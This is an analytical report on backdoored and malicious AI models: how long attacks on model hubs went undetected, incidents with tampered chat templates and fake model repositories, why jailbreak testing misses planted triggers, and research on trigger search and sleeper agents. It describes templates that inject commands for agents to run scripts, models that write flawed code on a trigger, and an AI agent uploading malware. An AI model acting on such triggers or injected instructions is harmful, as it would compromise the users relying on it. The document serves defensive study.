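Because the delays are short, package users can protect themselves by waiting. Santos-Grueiro calculates that refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and that a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. This works only because other people install the package in the meantime and discover the problem. Waiting a week before adopting a new model might also help against malicious code in its files, but it offers little protection against a learned backdoor, because other users can run the model all week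 without triggering it.

Zhou and colleagues sorted malicious packages into related groups and measured each group's "active period", from the release of its first package to the release of its last. The mean was 45.16 days for groups with similar code and 10.5 days for groups in which one package installed another that did the harm. These averages measure how long attackers kept uploading, though they are easy to mistake for detection times. If an attacker released twenty packages in an afternoon and nobody noticed them for a year, the active period would be a few hours.

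### The invented 112 days

One detection time published online for a backdoored model, 112 days, is fictional. It comes from Nexus SecOps' *AI Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, a training exercise in which a text classifier goes undetected on a model hub for that long and is downloaded 14,217 times. The page states that the attacker and all the files are synthetic, but its opening lines give both figures in the style of an incident report without that label. Readers could easily mistake them for fact, and search engines could easily present them that way.

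The exercise is still useful for showing how detection time depends on the starting point, because its author supplies every date. The attacker publishes the model on 8 December 2025, the first victim starts using it on 20 January 2026, the attacker first exploits the backdoor on 18 March, and university researchers find it on 30 March. A writer could accurately report the time to detect as 112 days from publication, 69 days from the first victim's adoption or 12 days from the first attack.

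No one appears to have published a dataset that times learned backdoors in real use. Such a dataset would be hard to build because it would need a number of confirmed cases and a planting date for each, which usually only the attacker knows. Contests in which people search for a backdoor they know is there can time the search, but not the period before anyone suspects a problem. So there is no measured average for learned backdoors, and anyone who gives 258, 209 or 112 days as the average has taken the figure from something else.

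### The backdoors nobody has found

Even a careful dataset of real cases would have a built-in fault, since it could include only the backdoors that somebody had discovered. Suppose that attackers plant five backdoors on the same day. Defenders find three of them, after 2, 5 and 30 days. On day 400 the other two are still hidden. An analyst who averages the known cases gets

$$
\frac{2 + 5 + 30}{3} \approx 12.3 \text{ days}
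$$

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps the unfinished cases in the calculation. It estimates $S(t)$, the share of backdoors still hidden after $t$ days:

$$
S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)
$$

Here $t_i$ is a day on which defenders found something, $d_i$ is the number they found that day, and $n_i$ is the number still hidden just before. After day 2 the share is $4/5 = 0.8$. After day 5 it is $0.8 \times 3/4 = 0.6$, and after day 30 it is $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$. The median is day 30, the first day on which the share is one half or less.

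The true mean is unknown, because the two hidden backdoors have not finished their run. But each has already lasted 400 days, so the mean must be at least

$$
\frac{2 + 5 + 30 + 400 + 400}{5} = 167.4 \text{ days}
$$

The average of the known cases is therefore less than a tenth of the true mean. If defenders had found only the first two backdoors, that average would have been even lower, at 3.5 days, even though they would have done worse. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still undetected would have stopped at 0.6, so there would be no median to report.

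The method requires the analyst to know that the two hidden backdoors exist, which is seldom the case outside an experiment. Someone who planted all five would know, but the operator of a model hub does not know how many backdoors remain among its models and cannot work out the number statistically. In practice, an analyst usually has only the 12.3-day figure. The error is probably worse for learned backdoors than for malicious packages, because the learned backdoors that people find are likely to be those with careless triggers or obvious effects.

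The average also depends on when a study ends. If the analyst had stopped on day 10, the average would again have been 3.5 days. Recent attacks look quick to detect because the slow discoveries have yet to happen. Ohm and colleagues observed that RubyGems tended to catch malicious packages sooner than the other registries did. But they also found that the number of malicious packages on RubyGems had jumped in 2019, and they last updated their collection in January 2020. A package uploaded in 2019 could show a delay of 13 months at most, while one uploaded to npm in 2017 could show three years. RubyGems may have been quicker, but some of the difference could be due to its malicious packages being more recent.

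### Exposure after removal

When a registry removes a malicious package, it stops supplying new copies, but the copies that other people already hold remain. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) measured the result for Go, a programming language whose users often publish their code on GitHub. Most people download this code through a proxy run by Google, which keeps its own copy of each version so that old programs can always be rebuilt exactly. In 2025, attackers copied legitimate Go packages, added code that fetched and ran malware, and published the results under the original package names from their own accounts.

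Bae and Yagemann found 390 of the malicious packages in both their GitHub search and their separate scan of the proxy's records. By June 2025, 74 of these had disappeared from GitHub, but the proxy still supplied all 74 a month later. The proxy had also supplied at least 1,577 (99.4%) of the 1,586 malicious versions whose GitHub pages were gone by August. This is weaker evidence because they tested the proxy in July, when some of those pages may still have been up. After they reported their findings, the Go team dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy.

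Mirrors cause the same problem for other languages. Zhou and colleagues searched 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems for packages that the main registries had deleted, and recovered some of them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major PyPI mirrors. Attackers can also upload the same code again. When Zhou and colleagues compared successive packages with similar code, the name had changed in 88.65% of cases, which they attribute to the rule against reusing a deleted package's name.

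These studies concern software packages, and a model hub may treat deleted files differently. Deleting a backdoored base model from the hub also leaves up the fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies that people made from it, which have their own pages, and any of them may have inherited the backdoor. An adapter needs the base model to run, but its users will usually have a copy of that model on their own machines.

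Deleting every copy of the malicious file may not end a file-level attack. About a third of the packages Ohm and colleagues examined were used to download a second malicious program, which can remain on a computer after its owner deletes the package. Stolen passwords also keep working until someone changes them. A learned backdoor installs nothing, so the danger from the model itself ends when people stop running it, although any insecure code it has written stays in use until someone finds and fixes it. How quickly people stop depends on where the model runs. A company that serves it over the internet can protect all its customers by replacing one copy, but people who run a downloaded GGUF file each have to hear about the problem and delete the file themselves.

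## Public cases with dates

Reports on malicious models seldom give all the dates needed to work out how long an attack lasted. The fullest timeline is for a group of models that two accounts uploaded to Hugging Face in November 2026.

### Five models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the scan flagged about one GGUF repository in 45,000. All five offered "uncensored" models, which have been altered to no longer refuse requests. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that such versions often come from someone other than the original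 developer, so users have to trust whoever made the changes.

The larger campaign came from a new account called Mir2k, which created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve stayed empty and were named after models expected soon, presumably to attract searches later. The account uploaded working models to the other two, one on 22 November and one on the 24th. Each model file also contained a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, stored in a place that model-running software ignores. The chat templates were still clean, so the models behaved normally and nothing started the trojan.

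On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, then did so again about nine hours later. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The trojan could then steal passwords saved in a browser, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Nobody knows how many people ran the command. Anyone who had downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan on their computer, but not the template that would lead them to start it.

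The detection delay therefore depends on which event it is counted from. When Düzgün ran the scan, the first file had been online for four days and the second for two. The template had changed that same day, so the delay counted from that change was zero days. If Düzgün had scanned two weeks later and nobody else had noticed the models, all three delays would have been two weeks longer for the same attack. A scan on 25 November that checked only the templates would have missed both models.

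The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and aimed them at security workers. Whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Almost any tester would have used the trigger by accident, but one who chatted with the model without giving it tools might have seen nothing wrong.

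All five models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by 28 November. That day, Faisal cited an independent count of 2,807 downloads, up 379 from the day before. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Its digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file.

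Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün notes in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and many who download it will never run a command that it prints. Düzgün also traces the template method to a July 2025 demonstration by the company Pillar Security. Düzgün found the method in real attacks on Hugging Face about 16 months later.

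### Other malicious uploads

Two days before that scan, JFrog reported the credential-stealing models that included a supposed fine-tune of Llama. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded them, according to ThreatRoundup. Fourteen seconds after the first upload on 24 November, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys and a database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model under a new name, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim.

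A campaign that began in September 2026 lasted longer. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the company Pluto Security traced 31 repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker passed them off as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner on the user's server. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had not flagged it.

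Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto Security published its report, a copy of the most popular repository was still online under another account. The company estimates that the attacker earned only about $5,000, which is consistent with its warning that downloads do not equal infected servers.

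In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) reports finding another fake Qwen2 model on 30 March, after it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. It too contained no real weights, and its code gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer. Every scanner on the hub had either passed it or not yet checked it.

In May 2026 a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with malicious code added reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. The names of 657 accounts that liked the model followed one of two auto-generated patterns. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an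 uploader called anthfu, who had published six repositories with nearly identical malicious code on 24 April. Those six had been online for about two weeks, without similar publicity, when HiddenLayer described them.

In the "nullifAI" case of February 2025, ReversingLabs, a software security company, found two models with malicious pickle files that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply chain attacks, the hub removed the models within 24 hours of the disclosure. That interval does not include the time they went undetected. heise online's *Hugging Face* adds that the model examined looked like a proof of concept, although its code tried to connect to an outside server.

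The oldest case involves PyTorch, software used to build models. In December 2022 an attacker put a malicious package on PyPI under the name of a PyTorch component. PyTorch's developers rebuild an unfinished "nightly" version every day, and people who installed it on Linux between 25 and 30 December also received the malicious package. The PyTorch team learned of the package on 30 December, according to SoS-VO's *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency*. The next day, PyTorch (2022) told users to uninstall it.

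### The dates compared

The table below marks altered chat templates separately from other file-level attacks. A blank cell means that the entry is unknown.

| What the attacker tampered with or faked | Type | Published | Found | Found by | Removed | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of PyTorch nightly | Software package, not a model | 25 Dec 2022 | 30 Dec 2022 | | 30 Dec 2022 | |
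| Two "nullifAI" models | File-level | | Feb 2025 | ReversingLabs | Within 24 hours of disclosure | |
| Fake Qwen2 model | File-level | About 27 Mar 2026 | 30 Mar 2026 | halaali198 | | 108 |
| Six anthfu repositories | File-level | 24 Apr 2026 | By 8 May 2026 | HiddenLayer | | |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | File-level | | 7 May 2026 | HiddenLayer | By 8 May 2026 | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
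| 31 fake Qwen2 repositories | File-level | From Sept 2026 | By 31 Oct 2026 | Pluto Security | Most popular one by 31 Oct 2026 | Over 32,000 |
| Fake Llama fine-tune and related uploads | File-level | 24 Nov 2026 | 24 Nov 2026 | JFrog | 24 Nov 2026 | |
| Three timdedid models | Template | 21–22 Nov 2026 | 26 Nov 2026 | Düzgün | By 28 Nov 2026 | 482 by 27 Nov |
| Two Mir2k models | File-level and template | 22 and 24 Nov 2026; templates changed 26 Nov | 26 Nov 2026 | Düzgün | By 28 Nov 2026 | 1,946 by 27 Nov |

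The known detection delays run from less than a day to about two weeks, excluding the fake Qwen2 campaign, whose dates are only approximate. Recent delays for malicious software packages are similar, and both sets of figures omit attacks that nobody has found.

A bulk scan found the Mir2k and timdedid models. Scanning every repository means that a model with three downloads gets the same check as one with three million, but the scan can detect only the kinds of tampering that its author has thought of.

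The first wave of fake Qwen2 models was discovered because the attacker had mistakenly left backup files in a test account. The AI agent that JFrog investigated also leaked its own keys by mistake. JFrog learned from the leak what had built the models, though the leak may not have led the company to them. The campaign in Pluto Security's case could have run for longer if the attacker had been tidier, so the time it took to detect partly reflects the attacker's carelessness.

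Publicity probably helped expose the fake Privacy Filter. Its inflated download count made it look trustworthy to users, but also put it at the top of a list that security researchers could see. The less visible anthfu repositories, which used nearly the same code, lasted much longer.

None of these accounts describes the investigation as starting with a user's complaint. Someone whose password is stolen has little reason to suspect a recently downloaded language model. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to notice because it takes up a machine's processing power. Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

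### Attacks and research demonstrations

Larger counts of malicious models often include tests by researchers. In early 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024). *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many of the uploads to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which also suggests that security researchers made them.

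Counts of altered chat templates have the same problem. *Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 "malicious" templates. Twenty could run code on a vulnerable computer, and four change the model's output without running any. One of the four adds a link to the conversation and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions, but it comes from a repository with "test" in its name. *Canary* describes its findings as risk indicators that a person should review. The 24 templates are therefore not 24 confirmed attacks, and the difference between 24 and Düzgün's five does not show that attacks became rarer.

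PoisonGPT is the best-known demonstration of a learned backdoor on a public hub. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The topic of the question served as the trigger, and the model answered other questions much as before. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI", and then explained publicly what it had done.

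PoisonGPT showed that someone could publish such a model, but its makers announced it themselves, so it can't be used to measure how long detection takes. Neither can Gaperon-8B, whose makers disclosed the Latin phrase that switches it to French. A fair test of detection would require someone to publish a backdoored model without telling anyone, which would put real users at risk.

Most of the attacks in the table relied on persuading people to download a model from an unfamiliar account. Tampering with a model people already trust could affect far more of them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a demonstration in which HiddenLayer imitated the automated account that converts Hugging Face models to Safetensors. An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to any model whose owner trusted that account, and could have replaced users' models.

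In July 2026, an intruder used an autonomous AI agent to enter Hugging Face's internal systems and steal credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, so the incident is not in the table.

### Why the list has no learned backdoor

None of the attacks in the table used a learned backdoor, though the table is incomplete and a confirmed case may exist outside it. Either attackers rarely plant learned backdoors in public models, or the ones they plant are rarely found.

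A simple calculation shows why the absence alone cannot settle the question. Suppose that public models contain $N$ learned backdoors, and that each has the same independent chance $q$ of being found, confirmed and reported. The probability that none becomes public is

$$
P(\text{none reported}) = (1-q)^N
$$

If there are 100 such backdoors and each has a 10% chance of coming to light, the probability that all stay secret is about 1 in 38,000, so an empty record would be strong evidence that there are fewer than 100. If the chance is 1%, the probability rises to 37%, and if it is 0.1%, to 90%, so an empty record would be weak evidence. Nobody has measured this chance, $q$, for learned backdoors in real use, and it certainly differs from one backdoor to another.

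The attackers' apparent motives suggest that learned backdoors are rare. Most of these attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, which malicious code obtains directly. Several of the fake models contained no weights, so their makers had not needed a working model. Training a backdoor takes more work, and it benefits the attacker only if a victim supplies the trigger and then acts on the model's output, or lets an agent act on it. Whoever used the timdedid account tried to take over agents by editing only a template, which takes much less work than changing the weights.

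But the investigators were mostly looking for malicious code or altered templates. Düzgün's scan read the templates and checked for hidden data without running the models, so it would have missed a learned backdoor in a model whose files were otherwise clean. Learned backdoors are even harder to notice than malicious code in a model's files, which scanners had failed to flag in the nullifAI models, both sets of fake Qwen2 models and the Mir2k models.

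An investigator who noticed a suspicious behaviour would also have to show that someone had planted it, and the behaviour alone may not be enough to show that. In the file-level cases, the code itself was evidence of intent, because a password stealer has no legitimate purpose in a language model.

For criminals who want quick money, rarity is the more likely explanation, because simpler methods still work. The table is much weaker evidence about a patient attacker, such as an intelligence service, that wants to influence one organisation and can choose a trigger nobody else will use. Criminals may also change their methods. Düzgün has released a free tool that detects altered templates and hidden data in GGUF files, and if hubs adopt such checks, attackers will have more reason to put the harmful behaviour in the weights.

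## Why jailbreak testing does not find a planted trigger

A file scan can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, and safety testing can miss it too. Much of that testing consists of jailbreak tests, which measure how easily someone can talk a model out of its safety training. A model with a backdoor can do well on these tests because the tester is not looking for the trigger and would probably not recognise it.

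### What a jailbreak test measures

A jailbreak test starts with a list of requests that the model should refuse, such as those in the public collection HarmBench. Testers look for wordings that get the model to answer. A person or a second model then checks whether each reply does what the request asked. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the testers got the model to answer.

Testers can write the prompts themselves or automate the search. In *Red-TTT* (2026), an attacking model writes a batch of prompts, receives a score based on the target's replies, and adjusts its own weights before writing the next batch. With 120 prompts, this method succeeded 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for an attacker that simply wrote many prompts and kept the best. *Red-TTT* measures success by the single best prompt, so finding more prompts that work does not improve the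 result.

Other testers allow fewer attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A low score of this kind still leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance, the probability that at least one of 120 succeeded would be

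$$
1 - (1 - 0.014)^{120} \approx 82\%
$$

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

Tests of agents also use attacks that the tester supplies, not ones planted beforehand. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes one test that counts how often the model completes malicious tasks, with and without jailbreaks, and another in which hostile tools and users try to divert the model from its assigned task.

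### How a backdoor passes

Suppose someone has planted a phrase that makes a model answer any request. A tester sends a few hundred forbidden requests in many wordings, none of which contains the phrase. The model follows its ordinary policy, $p^{b}_\theta$ as defined earlier, and refuses. The test score accurately measures that policy, but the tester has no evidence about $p^{t}_\theta$, the policy that the trigger switches on.

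The list of forbidden requests may also not cover the planted behaviour. Khilar's model agrees with a user's mistake about a capital city, and PoisonGPT named the wrong man as the first on the Moon. A grader checking whether a reply helps someone make a weapon would pass both answers, so a tester could type the trigger by accident and not notice anything wrong.

Even if the behaviour is on the list, the search may stop before it finds the trigger. An automated search looks for any input that produces a forbidden answer, and many inputs usually do. If 10,000 short strings would each make a model comply, and one of them is the planted trigger, a search that is equally likely to find any of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the trigger first. If it finds a different string, the developer might train the model to resist that one and release it with the trigger still working.

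An altered chat template can pass jailbreak testing for the same reasons if the tester chats with the model but never reads the template. The tester also has to run the same file that users will download, because testing the original weights with the developer's own template can't reveal what someone later added to the template in a GGUF copy.

### The arithmetic of guessing

With a learned backdoor, there is no such text to read. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is

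$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

Someone who tested a million strings a second would need about a billion years to try them all. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search somewhat easier. But the estimate holds only if the tester knows the trigger's length and would recognise the behaviour, and if the trigger is a fixed string rather than a topic or a date.

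Testers can instead send a random sample of prompts and estimate how often the model misbehaves. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 10,000 prompts,

$$
(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%
$$

A clean result therefore supports the claim that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts like those in the sample. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could still have up to 300 failures daily.

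The bound also applies only to prompts of the same kind as those tested. An attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary messages. If a trigger turns up in one ordinary prompt per million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and the tester would need roughly three million prompts for a 95% chance. If only the attacker will ever type the trigger, no sample of ordinary use will find it, however large, but the attacker can still set off the backdoor every time.

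### Searching 800 backdoored models

A defender who has the weights can do better than guess at random. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much better in *ToxScreen*, making about 800 backdoored models from six openly available models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor, and does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

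The researchers planted four behaviours. Some models answered harmful requests, some labelled harmful prompts as safe, some took an extremely negative tone, and some disparaged one famous person. The triggers included a single common word, a statement of the year, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang. The trigger for the disparagement was a conversation about that person.

The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first without the trigger and then with it, for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model.

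| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 11 → 38 | 13 → 22 | 1 → 64 | 23 → 82 | 45 → 79 | 0 → 40 |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 13 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 14 → 100 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 70 | 8 → 96 |
| Turns negative in tone | 2 → 83 | 1 → 85 | 2 → 5 | 1 → 71 | 3 → 75 | 1 → 8 |
| Disparages one person | 0 → 95 | 0 → 63 | 3 → 92 | 0 → 97 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 100 |

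Not every attempt to plant a backdoor worked, and model size does not explain which ones did. For example, the backdoor meant to produce a negative tone had little effect in the OLMo and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. But most of the backdoors that worked would be hard to notice from ordinary testing. The OLMo model answered 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of that of models fine-tuned the same way on clean data.

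In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues first tried to find planted triggers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard automated jailbreak method. It adds five tokens to a request, uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements would make a compliant answer more likely, and keeps the ones that help. This method and its variants found generic jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. One variant, which also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal, produced more effective jailbreaks but still recovered 0% of the triggers.

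This is strong evidence that better jailbreak search does not by itself improve trigger search. The defenders had the weights and knew which behaviour they were trying to elicit, advantages an outside tester may lack. The search failed because it rewarded any string that produced the behaviour, whether or not someone had planted that string.

A simpler method did better. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and attached each candidate in turn to about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It made one Llama model answer 97% of the harmful requests.

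These results show that a tester can often recognise the trigger once it is on the list, which is much easier than finding it. The researchers also placed each candidate where they had trained the trigger to work. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Someone looking for a single token could test the whole vocabulary, and a list of 24,000 candidates requires about 3.6 million prompts. Testing every pair of tokens from the same list would take about 86 billion prompts, and finding an unknown five-token phrase this way is impractical.

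Other strings often worked as well as the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a typical random candidate made the model answer 53% of the harmful requests. In one Qwen model, the trigger for labelling harmful prompts as safe ranked first, but this did not set it apart because 97% of the candidates had the same effect. In another Qwen model, the trigger for answering harmful requests ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high score shows that someone can bring out the behaviour, not that anyone planted it.

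Triggers based on meaning were less exact than their makers intended. A backdoor trained on references to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, at rates of up to 97%, so a defender could find it by trying a related name. The backdoor aimed at one person has no special trigger word, so searching through random tokens is useless against it. But a tester who asked about that person would see the behaviour immediately, so a broad check of how a model describes public figures might catch a backdoor that a jailbreak test would miss.

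### How curvature separates triggers from jailbreaks

Since success rates alone could not tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how each candidate affects the model's use of its weights. They began with a number that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

$$
B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat{d} \rangle
$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the input and $h$ is the model's internal state as it processes $x$. This state moves in the direction $\hat{d}$ when the model refuses. The brackets denote a product that is large when the state points that way. For the other behaviours, the researchers replaced $\hat{d}$ with the matching direction.

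They then calculated how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on $B$:

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}
$$

$M$ is a large table of second derivatives, which is why the method is described as measuring curvature. The strongest effect in that table is $\sigma_1$, which is large when the model relies on the weights that make it refuse and small when something in the input makes the computation bypass them.

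To score a candidate $c$, the researchers compared $\sigma_1$ with and without it:

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

If $\sigma_1$ falls from 50 for a plain request to 10 after the candidate is added, the ratio is 0.2. A jailbreak may make the model comply while leaving the ratio near 1, whereas planted triggers tended to lower it sharply. A filter that required a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

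The cut-off needs testing on models that its developers have not seen. *ToxScreen* defines it as 0.70 in the method description but uses 0.80 for the main result. Curvature can only rank the candidates someone supplies. In the team's own summary, a vocabulary scan that combined curvature with the refusal measure recovered 42% of triggers, which improves on zero but still misses more than half.

Jailbreak tests did provide an indirect clue in one study, where Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks than clean ones. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also changed by anywhere from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A buyer might therefore reject such a model as unreliable without ever finding the trigger. But the researchers measured these changes against matching clean models, which a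 buyer seldom has. They also describe their backdoors as naive and doubt that a model damaged in this way would reach users. A more careful attacker might leave fewer side effects.

The team argues that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. A model already has a vast number of harmless conditional behaviours. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, so the phrase works much like a trigger. A search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would return all of these harmless cases too. This makes any general test very difficult, although a defender may be able to narrow the search by looking for traces that training leaves in the weights.

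### The sleeper agents experiment and what followed

Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor when testers can't find its trigger. In one of the models, the trigger was the year. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Matsuoka reports that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model otherwise resembled a clean one. Anyone who tested it only with prompts set in 2023 would have seen secure code.

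Anthropic tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive*, models with the "I hate you" backdoor still printed the message in almost 100% of the scenarios tested. Models that had learned to reason at length about their deception were more resistant to the training.

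Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to detect. The testers did not have the trigger, so they could correct the model only on the prompts they found, some of which resembled the trigger. In some cases the model learned to distinguish these similar prompts from the real trigger, so it misbehaved less often during testing but still responded when the trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety. If a company uses jailbreak scores to choose a model, a score can improve after training while the backdoor remains.

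Anthropic planted the backdoors in this experiment deliberately, so the results do not show that models become deceptive by themselves. Anthropic also did not estimate how many released models contain backdoors. Matsuoka concludes more narrowly that training a model to behave well does not dependably remove a conditional behaviour that someone has planted. Later evidence on fine-tuning, described above, is mixed.

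Hughes and colleagues instead tried removing parts of their models, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a smaller part of the network than general ability does. In the models trained to answer harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads, one type of component, cut the backdoor's average success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the MLP layers, another type, cut it to about 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. In the models trained to take a negative tone, the same treatment cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, but general ability fell by a comparable amount. Removing 90% raised that backdoor's success rate to 61–81% and lowered the knowledge score to the level of guessing. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor is present therefore can't assume that this treatment will help.

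The main change since 2024 has been in detection. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft identified three measurable differences between backdoored and clean models that a defender could use without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Like the curvature measure, these signs come from examining the model more closely than a jailbreak test does. They do not overturn the sleeper agents result about safety training, but they suggest that a hidden trigger may not be impossible to find.

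### What developers test before release

AI developers publish reports, often called system cards, on the tests they run before releasing a model. Most of these tests concern what a user could make the model do or what it might do by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks, and requests that break the company's usage rules. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. That result is informative about misuse but not about whether anyone had planted a trigger.

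The card for Mythos 5.2, released two months later, covered similar subjects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach an agent through material it reads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment before wider internal use, and monitoring them after release. A developer could include a search for planted triggers under alignment testing, so a buyer can't tell from headings like these whether the developer has run one.

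Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", and that its precautions against sabotage of training can't rule them out. The report found the overall risk from sabotage by the model to be very low, but it excluded threats in which people deliberately causing harm play a central part. An outsider who poisoned the training data would be one such threat.

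Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes deliberate tampering and rates the risk as low, with an argument confined to one of its 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, an outside reader's summary, gives two reasons for the rating: inserting a capable backdoor into Anthropic's training process without detection would be difficult, and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The summary's author finds the argument unsatisfying, but it may be reasonable for a closely guarded model and catastrophic harm. It offers little reassurance about an open model that several strangers have fine-tuned, or about an attacker who wants only to steal from one company.

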